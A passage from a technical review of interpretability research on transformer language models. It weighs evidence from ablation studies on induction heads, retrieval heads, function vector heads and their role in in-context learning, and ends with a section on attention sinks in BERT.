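The model learns $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. This mixing makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in token-loss difference, and deeper models showed it earlier than before.

They also ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models. In those without feed-forward parts, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. They had no ablations for the full-scale models, and their own summary of the evidence reflects this:

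| Share of the token-loss difference due to induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward parts | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

"Medium" seems generous for the bottom right cell. It rests mainly on timing, and the large models had only about 15 saved copies each, so two changes could fall in the same interval without being closely linked. Olsson and colleagues themselves point out that the models may at this stage be learning to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one result among several, and larger models have more heads with which to form other combinations. (Whether induction heads also drive accuracy on worked examples in a prompt is a separate question, because the token-loss difference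 doesn't measure that.)

People often cite the paper for the claim in that cell. Later work provides good evidence for a much weaker claim, that large models contain induction heads.

### Induction heads exist well beyond the small models

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured induction scores in 12 decoders, from Pythia 70M to Llama 2 7B, including four sizes of GPT-2. The scores were similar across sizes. The highest score in a model rose slightly with size, while the average of the top 2% of heads fell. Part of the rise may come from searching more heads, since Llama 2 7B has 1,024 and Pythia 70M has 48. The fall is also unsurprising, because the top 2% is about 20 heads in Llama 2 7B and only one in Pythia 70M.

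Most induction heads were in the early to middle layers. In the Pythia models, they appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and Trott found that previous-token heads form at about the same point. Yin and Steinhardt checked only eight points in training, so we can't tell from their data which of the two kinds of head forms first.

Grouped-query attention does not prevent induction heads from forming. In Gemma 2 2B, which uses it, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found an induction head in layer 15 with a score of 0.94 and others in layers 4, 17 and 22. The strongest of these heads was mostly inactive on ordinary text, like its counterparts in GPT-2, so an experimenter who looked only at such text could easily overlook it.

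### Removing induction heads from Qwen2.5 and Llama

*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters depend on their induction heads. The task was harder than plain repetition. Each sequence joined blocks of the same few tokens at random, with each block in one of several fixed orders, such as "b c a" or "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in the first of these blocks and "b" in the second, so a head that attended to every token that had followed "c" would be little help.

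All three models learned to predict these sequences. Some of their induction heads, mostly in later layers, picked out the successor from the right kind of block, while others in earlier layers attended to all successors alike. The same split appeared in ordinary sentences. In a text that mentioned San Antonio and San Francisco and then made clear that the writer preferred the city with the Alamo, one later-layer head gave more weight to "Antonio" after "San", while an earlier-layer head gave both names about equal weight.

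When Saanum and colleagues zeroed all induction heads, the two smaller models' accuracy fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads did little harm. This is strong evidence that these models need induction heads to continue unfamiliar sequences. Saanum and colleagues also repeated some of the experiments on four other small decoders from different developers.

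Saanum and colleagues also zeroed a previous-token head in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B and examined the effect on an induction head in layer 14. The induction head still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right block. They conclude that the previous-token head passes on wider context as well as the last token. If the circuit had only two heads, the induction head should also have lost its ability to find successors. Since it didn't, other heads must also have been supplying the "preceded by" label. Each half of the circuit in a real model is therefore probably a group of heads with overlapping functions.

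*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found similar compensation among the induction heads themselves. In Pythia 160M, some heads grew stronger when others became much weaker, whereas in the tiny Pythia 14M the heads mostly changed in the same direction.

Larger models can also copy the meaning of a text when they can't copy its exact words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy exact tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words or ideas. When the outputs of 32 token induction heads were replaced with their averages, several models, including Llama 3 8B, began to paraphrase passages they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Llama 3 8B also rewrote a piece of Python code in a different but still correct form. Pythia 6.9B stopped copying too, but its paraphrases were much poorer. So at 7 to 8 billion parameters, token induction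 heads still have a clear causal role in verbatim copying, but models keep some ability to reuse earlier text without them.

### Retrieval heads in long texts

Copying from a distance matters most when a model has to find a fact in a long document. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) took induction heads as one of their starting points and looked for heads that do this. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in an unrelated text of up to 50,000 tokens and asked a question that the sentence answers. A head gets credit for a token in the needle if it attends to that token more than to any other while the model is generating the same token. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which it gets credit, so a head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9.

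In every model Wu and colleagues examined, from 6 to 34 billion parameters and including the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Models trained further for chat or longer texts kept largely the same retrieval heads. With the top 50 retrieval heads masked, every model tested scored below 50 on finding the needle. Masking random heads did much less harm. With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, the models typically recovered part of the needle sentence, but they increasingly made up an answer as more were masked.

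Many of these heads seem to be induction heads working over longer distances. *HeadMem* (2026) selected heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral that match words in a question to a text, and found that, as a group, they also show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. The ablation results in Llama were less clear. Masking the top 16 heads did more damage than masking 20 of 23 random sets of the same size. With 64 heads, masking the selected set did more damage than masking any of the ten random sets.

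The heads a search finds also depend on the task. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues ranked retrieval heads on eight tasks that involve extracting facts from company filings. In each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, removing the heads found on one task broadly damaged performance on the others as well. But the tasks whose heads caused the most damage when removed were not consistent across models.

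A more basic limit of Wu and colleagues' score is that it counts only literal copying. Suppose a text says that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who has been to Paris. A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and adds information favouring "Yuki" would get no credit, because the attended token differs from the answer. On questions of this kind, the top head's score under the literal criterion fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

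Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore score what a head writes. Their method, LOCOS, calculates how much a head's output from position $j$ raises the score of the correct answer $y$:

$$\phi_j=\alpha_j\;u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $W_O v_j$ is what the head writes for each unit of attention, and $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that makes the model output $y$. A head with an attention weight of 0.08 can contribute more than one with a weight of 0.30 if what the second head writes is irrelevant to $y$. LOCOS sums these contributions over the needle and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of text elsewhere.

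They then disabled the top heads by replacing their queries with an average, so that the heads no longer responded to content. In Qwen3-8B, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones (ROUGE-L, from 0 to 1) changed as follows:

| 50 heads disabled | Overlap with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top heads by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top heads by LOCOS's comparison, using attention alone | 0.148 |
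| Top heads by Wu and colleagues' score | 0.292 |

Random heads made little difference at any number up to 50. Recall of facts from training and simple arithmetic also stayed close to normal, so the model had not simply broken down. On two other long-text tests, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20.

The method worked less consistently in the other five models, which have between 12 and 32 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 27B, disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone lowered the score to 0.118, while disabling 20 LOCOS heads lowered it only to 0.369. Across all six models and the two long-text tests, disabling LOCOS heads did the most damage in 6 of 12 comparisons. In five of the six models, it also hurt literal retrieval, so literal and non-literal retrieval share some heads. These results are good evidence that small groups of heads are still responsible for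 using information from a long text in models of up to 32 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence about induction heads in the strict sense, because a head that turns "Eiffel Tower" into "Yuki" does more than copy.

Gema and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models or hybrids with state-space layers. State-space layers, like linear attention, don't keep past tokens as separate entries, so the few full-attention layers in such hybrids would probably have to contain the retrieval heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that a few such layers are enough. In a test of retrieving a hidden seven-digit number, a small decoder with full attention throughout scored 49.7, a three-to-one hybrid scored 58.2, and a model with only sliding-window attention scored 14.3. Adding a purpose-built copying head to the sliding-window model raised its score to 99.4. Future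 models might therefore copy with a dedicated component instead of ordinary attention heads.

### Does grouped-query attention concentrate the circuit?

If the circuit spreads over more heads as models grow, it becomes harder to study and monitor. Venkatesh (*Architecture, Not Scale*, 2026) argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than size. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention.

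It covered three tasks. One was induction on random tokens. The second was indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". The third was factual recall, such as naming the capital of France, both on facts that the model in question knew and on facts that all models in its family knew. For each task, Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the performance:

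| Model | Induction | Indirect object | Facts the model knows | Facts its family shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | more than 20 | 5 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 22 | 2 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 28 | 3 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh's explanation is that heads that share keys and values form a bottleneck. Most frontier models use such heads in some form, so they might be easier to analyse than people assume.

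The comparison can't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, because Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges this and notes that isolating the effect would take matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The prompts for factual recall also differed, with questions for Qwen2.5 and unfinished sentences for Pythia. Large differences also occur between models that all have grouped-query attention. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated grammar units, Gemma 3 4B lost five times as much accuracy as Llama 3.2 3B.

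The unit of counting is a further problem. In Pythia, removing one head removes one head. In Qwen2.5, removing one key-value head disables all six or seven query heads that share it. The next table gives the number of query heads that the induction ablations would have disabled if each one hit a different group:

| Model | Ablations | Query heads per ablation | Query heads disabled, at most | Share of all query heads |
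|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 22 | 1 | 22 | 5.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 28 | 1 | 28 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 7 | 14 | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 6 | 36 | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 7 | 42 | 5.4% |

Counted this way, the Qwen2.5 circuits are no more concentrated than those in Pythia. The true numbers are lower if several ablations hit the same group, and Venkatesh does not report which heads the induction ablations removed. The table also shows that the circuit's share of all heads in Pythia halves as model size increases, although Venkatesh concludes that the circuit spreads out with size because the count rises from 22 to 28.

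For the other two tasks, names and facts, the main worry is that the bottleneck in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B is in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer builds on that layer's output. If removing a head there disrupts basic processing of the tokens, the model will fail at almost anything, and the failure is little evidence of a circuit for names or facts. Venkatesh's controls, which removed heads or layers elsewhere, show that layer 0 is special but not that the damage is specific to the task. A test on ordinary text or an unrelated skill would help to show whether it is, as the arithmetic test did for LOCOS. This objection doesn't apply to the induction results in the same way, because the heads with high induction scores in those models are in the middle and later layers.

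Some of the figures also conflict. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the text gives eight ablations in one place and one in another, and the table gives one. This matters because Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the table is right, the number of heads doesn't change between those sizes, although the most important head moves from layer 4 to layer 0. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 97.2% drop in accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B came from removing one key-value head in layer 0 or all of them.

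The result for Pythia 160M looks unreliable too. Venkatesh concludes that the model has no measurable induction circuit, although one of its heads puts 67% of its attention on the token an induction head should attend to. The model's loss on the repeated tokens was 7.7 nats worse than chance. A model without induction heads should perform at about chance, so a loss this much worse suggests a problem with the test.

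Other work gives the bottleneck explanation mixed support. In a small model that compresses keys and values into one shared vector per token, *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found all five induction heads in a single layer and suggests that the compression forces them together, but the paper covers only one model and has no matched comparison. Wu and colleagues, however, found a similar share of retrieval heads in Llama 2 7B, which has separate keys and values for each head, and in Mistral 7B, which has grouped-query attention. Gema and colleagues disabled individual query heads in Qwen3-8B, which also has grouped-query attention, and removing the top five lowered the score only from 0.401 to 0.321. Retrieval is a different task from induction on random tokens, but these results are some evidence against the idea that grouped-query attention generally packs a function into one or two heads.

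## Whether induction heads explain learning from examples in the prompt

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads do more than copy repeated text, and may be behind the majority of in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model can use three English words and their French translations in the prompt to help it translate a fourth word. If the hypothesis is right, a small group of heads with a known circuit accounts for much of one of the most useful things language models do. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence "preliminary and indirect", a caveat that people who cite the paper often leave out.

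### Two measures under one name

Researchers measure in-context learning either by few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, or by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Olsson and colleagues used the loss difference because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and they expected the two measures to correlate on average.

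An induction head can make late tokens in a text much easier to predict, yet copy a wrong answer when a prompt teaches a task by example. Names and phrases recur often in a novel, so copying what followed them earlier helps prediction. In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the head at the last colon attends to the tokens that followed the earlier colons, "Athens" and "Beijing", and copying either gives a wrong answer. Researchers call a task abstractive if the answer has to come from outside the prompt, as "Cairo" does here, and extractive if the prompt contains it.

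Olsson and colleagues addressed this problem by suggesting that large models contain a looser kind of induction. It would match similar items as well as identical ones, and complete the pattern with something similar to what came before. A head could then treat "Egypt" like "Greece" and favour a capital city. Whether the heads that pass the standard test on random tokens also do this is an empirical question.

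### Early support in models with 8 to 66 billion parameters

The first evidence from a very large model seemed to favour the hypothesis. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied Meta's OPT-66B, which has 4,608 attention heads. For each of 14 tasks, they estimated how sensitive the model's loss was to each head, then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. They could remove far fewer of the feed-forward parts without hurting accuracy, about 20% when the prompt had no examples and only about 10% when it had some.

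To see whether the important heads were induction heads, Bansal and colleagues added up the prefix-matching scores of all heads and tracked how much of the total was left as they pruned heads, starting with the least important. The total fell slowly until 40% of the heads were gone, then steeply, so the least important heads did little prefix matching.

Bansal and colleagues found a correlation between a head's importance for learning from examples in the prompt and its induction score, but they never removed the induction heads themselves. The model needed 30% of its heads, almost 1,400, and far fewer than that had high induction scores. The same correlation would appear if the important heads were of another kind that also scores fairly well on the induction test.

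In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B and replaced each head's output with its average. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers, which rules out the explanation that early or middle layers are simply more fragile.

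In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated, as in "Q A Q A", and "Bar" if they didn't. In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy was as follows (guessing scores 50%):

| Model and task | Intact, % | Without top 1% induction heads | Without random 1% | Without top 3% induction heads | Without random 3% |
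|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The first row is striking because 1% is only about ten heads in Llama. For more ordinary tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples helped compared with none. On a task of judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads from Llama cut this benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On film reviews, removing the induction heads eliminated the benefit.

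Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. On the letter task, blocking this attention in 1% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy to 65.3%, not much better than removing those heads. They concluded that the heads contribute by matching and copying, but noted that other mechanisms might contribute too.

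### Function vector heads

A rival explanation already existed by then. Todd, Li and colleagues had found "function vector heads", whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate, such as "give the opposite" (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023).

To find them, Todd and colleagues first ran a model on many correct prompts for a task, such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers, as in "hot: small, big: cold, fast:", so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. Finally, they inserted one head's average from the correct prompts into the shuffled run and checked whether the right answer became more likely:

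$$\text{score}(h)=P\bigl(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_h \leftarrow \bar a_h\bigr)-P\bigl(y \mid \tilde p\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the correct answer, $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $\bar a_h$ is its average over correct prompts. If "slow" has a probability of 0.10 in the shuffled run and 0.25 after the insertion, the head scores 0.15. Averaging removes what is specific to any one prompt, so a head scores high only if it passes on something that all antonym prompts share.

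Adding up the averages of the highest-scoring heads gives the function vector. Todd and colleagues used 10 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way up the model and tested it on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and French translation:

| Model | Shuffled examples, % | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples, % | No examples plus vector |
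|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly with ten proper examples, so they show how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector starts a computation in later layers and doesn't contain the answer itself. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

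This is good evidence that function vectors exist in a 70-billion-parameter decoder and are enough to trigger simple tasks, but it doesn't show that the intact model depends on the heads that produce them. A complication is that, at the end of a prompt, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, where an induction head would also attend. Some, but not all, also show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

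### Removing one kind of head and keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt tried to separate the two explanations in 12 decoders with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score on repeated random tokens and a function vector score using Todd and colleagues' method, then compared the top 2% of heads on each score.

In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%, which in a model with 1,024 heads is one to three heads out of about 20. The zeros are less informative for the smallest models, where the top 2% is only one to three heads. Even so, in most models a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score. Function vector heads also tended to be slightly deeper in the network.

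Yin and Steinhardt then replaced between 1% and 20% of the heads with their average outputs and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. These tasks were separate from the 26 they used to score the heads. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy the most, and the gap grew with model size. But removing induction heads also lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, as Crosbie and Shutova had found.

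The second round of ablations is the important one. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, they now skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and they skipped the top induction heads when they removed function vector heads. With this exclusion, the two groups affected the two measures differently:

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function vector heads | Above 1 billion parameters, falls about as much as with random heads | Above 345 million parameters, the larger effect, but its lead shrinks with size |
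| Function vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Falls sharply, especially in larger models | The smaller effect |

In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, so studying only that model would have led to a different conclusion.

The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, because they are chosen for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, whereas induction heads are chosen for where they attend in random text. We should therefore expect function vector heads to matter more on few-shot tasks, even new ones. The result for induction heads is more informative. A head that copies a different token in each prompt would have an average output that suits none of the prompts, so it would get a low function vector score and stay in the induction group. If such heads were essential to few-shot accuracy, removing the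 group should have lowered it substantially, but in models with more than 1 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads did.

The reason the gap grows with size is less clear. Function vector scores showed no clear trend with model size, and they were low in Llama 2 7B, one of the two largest models. Removing heads also measures only the part of their contribution that the rest of the network cannot replace, and larger models may have more spare induction heads.

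### Why the earlier studies pointed to induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons for the disagreement. The most important is the choice of measure, because Olsson and colleagues never used few-shot accuracy in their ablations. Another is size, since those ablations covered only small models. Neither reason applies to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. The third reason, the correlation between induction scores and function vector scores, likely explains their result. If a few of Llama's top ten induction heads were also function vector heads, ablating those few could account for much of the lost accuracy.

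The attention-blocking experiment doesn't remove this doubt. On the letter task, Crosbie and Shutova blocked attention from each colon to the labels that followed earlier colons. A function vector head attends to those same labels to encode the task, so the block would disable it too.

The choice of tasks may also have contributed to the different results. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" mean nothing outside the prompt, and the correct label nearly always appears in the examples, so a head that attends to the right label and copies it solves the task. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks came from Todd and colleagues' collection, which includes antonyms and capital cities, and an average over 19 tasks can hide a few that depend on copying. So Crosbie and Shutova may be right about classification with arbitrary labels even if induction heads contribute little to few-shot learning in general. Testing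 this would require ablating induction heads on the same tasks while leaving the function vector heads intact.

### Do induction heads turn into function vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads of seven Pythia models through training. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 of 143,000, long after induction heads, and kept getting stronger until the end. Many of them started with high induction scores, which declined as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

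Yin and Steinhardt prefer to explain induction as a stepping stone, which the model learns first and partly replaces once it has something better. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads formed, well before strong function vector heads existed, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, a head could do both jobs, and its induction score could fall only because it now divides its attention between them. Yin and Steinhardt object that function vector heads with low induction scores still matter a great deal, but a model could contain both pure and mixed heads. The heads that carried "+1" in Ye and colleagues' arithmetic experiment look like an intermediate case, because they pass on an operation, whereas an induction head would pass on a token.

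A direct test of the stepping-stone idea is to prevent induction heads from forming and then measure few-shot learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by training two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, training ignored the prediction error on any token that the model could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7% of the total. This left little training signal for induction.

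| | Ordinary training | Copying not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose induction score ever exceeded 0.8 (of 128) | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens at step 5,000, % | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Few-shot accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks, % | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| The same, with the correct answer kept out of the examples, % | 15.1 | 22.1 |

A third model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens ignored, still copied with 93.5% accuracy, so training on fewer tokens did not cause the loss of copying. The last two rows show that the ordinary model got part of its few-shot score by copying answers that happened to appear in the examples. When it could not do this, it did worse than the model that could barely copy. Function vector heads also formed in the second model, which needed them for abstractive tasks.

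This counts against the strong form of the stepping-stone idea, since few-shot learning developed at about the usual time without the usual burst of induction heads. A weak form could still be true, because some prefix matching remained. Accuracy was also low in both models. The main comparison used one run of each, though Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in two more runs and at 2.8 billion parameters.

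Their results for the token-loss difference are stronger evidence against the original argument. In the ordinary model, the difference jumped early in training, as Olsson and colleagues had reported. In the model with little copying, it got worse over time, even while few-shot accuracy improved. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the difference using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model too. So the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues interpreted as the start of in-context learning was mostly caused by the model learning to copy.

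### Training models to copy more

If induction heads drove few-shot learning, extra training on copying might improve it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20, and phased them out as training went on. They used the same amount of computation with and without the snippets.

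Training on the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers of the two smaller models. Sabry and Belz write that their method reliably increases induction activity, but their measurements at 1 billion parameters don't support this. At that size, the model trained only on natural text had 12 heads with a positive copying score, compared with 6 in the model trained with the snippets. Few-shot results on standard benchmarks barely changed at any size. On tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the largest model did better when trained without the snippets.

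One of Sabry and Belz's results seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. In the model with 1 billion parameters and no snippets, removing the top induction heads lowered the score on those tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. They conclude that natural text produces induction heads that the model depends on. But they describe no step that spares function vector heads, so the result has the same weakness as Crosbie and Shutova's. They also selected heads layer by layer. Because 2% of a layer's 24 heads is less than one, they took one head from each of the 30 layers when they measured copying, and only 12 of those heads had a positive copying score. If the ablation used the same selection, most of the "induction heads" it removed did not copy. The random ablations are also noisy. In the smallest model, removing random heads raised the score by 17%.

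### Grown and looped models

The balance between the two kinds of head may also depend on how developers build a model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter decoder with two alternatives. The grown model started with four layers and became deeper during training by duplicating some of its layers. The looped model has 28 different layers and runs eight of them twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

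Duplicating layers also duplicates their heads. The grown model's 12 strongest induction heads came from only four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the 12 came from two of those four.

Kapl and colleagues then repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations with exclusion. In all three models, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. This replication is useful because a different group trained the models, which come from a different family. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one. So the finding that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot learning depends partly on the model being trained in the standard way. Developers have a reason to grow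 models instead, since doing so saved an estimated 26% of the training computation at this size, and outsiders can't tell whether a closed model was trained this way.

Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in a text, and their results reveal a flaw in the token-loss difference. Removing function vector heads raised the prediction error early in a text and by a similar amount at later positions, while removing induction heads did increasing damage as the text went on. If removing function vector heads raised the error by 0.30 at both the 50th and the 500th token, the token-loss difference would not change. If removing induction heads raised it by only 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.20 at the 500th, the difference would fall by 0.15, even though the damage was smaller at both positions. In the ordinary model, function vector heads did matter more, even for late tokens.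 The measure is therefore biased towards induction heads, because it subtracts any benefit already present at the 50th token.

### Heads that push against each other

All these ablations remove heads in groups, which can hide what individual heads do. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, focusing on heads that respond to the labels in the prompt's examples. The models had to infer a rule, such as "A if the two numbers add up to more than 7, otherwise B", from four examples. Some heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

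In one of these combinations, removing the supporting heads lowered the preference for the correct label by 0.25 nats, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. Someone who only removed both groups together would have concluded that none of these heads mattered. The models were close to guessing on some of these tasks (54.6% correct here), and Wang selected heads by a different method from Todd and colleagues, so the exact numbers may not hold for other function vector heads.

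The same problem could affect the result that induction heads matter no more than random ones. Among the ten heads with the strongest prefix matching in Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, two lowered the probability of the token they attended to. Removing such heads together with heads that raise that probability would understate what each kind contributes. The two effects are unlikely to cancel almost exactly in every model above 1 billion parameters, but Yin and Steinhardt's group ablations can't rule that out.

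### What survives of the 2022 claim

Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning by the token-loss difference, and their claim has held up fairly well by that definition. Induction heads affect this measure more than function vector heads do in most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested and in all three that Kapl and colleagues trained. It is still unknown whether induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference in large models, because comparing two groups of heads doesn't show what share either one explains. The gap between the two groups' effects narrows in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, which is a reason to doubt that induction heads account for most of it.

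Most people take the claim about induction heads to mean that these heads explain how models learn from examples in the prompt. That is probably wrong for abstractive tasks in standard decoders with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads may well be important for tasks where the model can find the answer among the examples, but no experiment described here has separated their contribution from that of function vector heads.

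More of the claim could hold if the definition of an induction head were broadened to include a head that matches "Egypt" with "Greece" and favours a capital city. Some function vector heads may then qualify, especially those that began as induction heads. But the test on repeated random tokens wouldn't reliably find them, so an experimenter who used it to locate the heads behind few-shot learning in a new model would mostly pick the wrong ones.

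Applying these findings to frontier models is extrapolation. The largest model Yin and Steinhardt studied has 7 billion parameters, and the evidence from Llama 2 70B shows only that function vectors can trigger a task. The relative importance of induction heads and function vector heads already changed between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, so there is little reason to assume that it stays the same from 7 billion to several trillion.

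## Attention sinks: from BERT's separator token to the first token

A large share of the attention in language models goes to tokens that carry almost no information, called attention sinks. Vig and Belinkov left out the first token when they studied GPT-2 because it acts as a sink. Researchers have measured sinks in BERT and in decoders with up to 405 billion parameters, a wider range of models than for any other finding from BERT.

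### BERT's separator token

BERT's input starts with a classification token and has a separator token after each of its two passages. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separators. Most of their texts were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the two separators about 1.6% combined. Heads in the earliest layers attended heavily to the classification token, and heads in the last layers attended heavily to periods and commas.

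Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. A head's attention weights have to sum to 1, so it must attend to something even when its function doesn't apply. Their best direct-object head fits this explanation, because at words that aren't nouns it attends mostly to the separator. If the separator instead gathered information about the whole passage for other heads to read, it should attend broadly to the passage, but it gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other separator.

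They supported this explanation with gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if one attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, these gradients are very small. The formula for a head's output shows what this means. If the output at token $i$ is $o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$ and the error is $L$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j$$

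so the gradient will be small if the value vector $v_j$ is short, however large the attention weight is.

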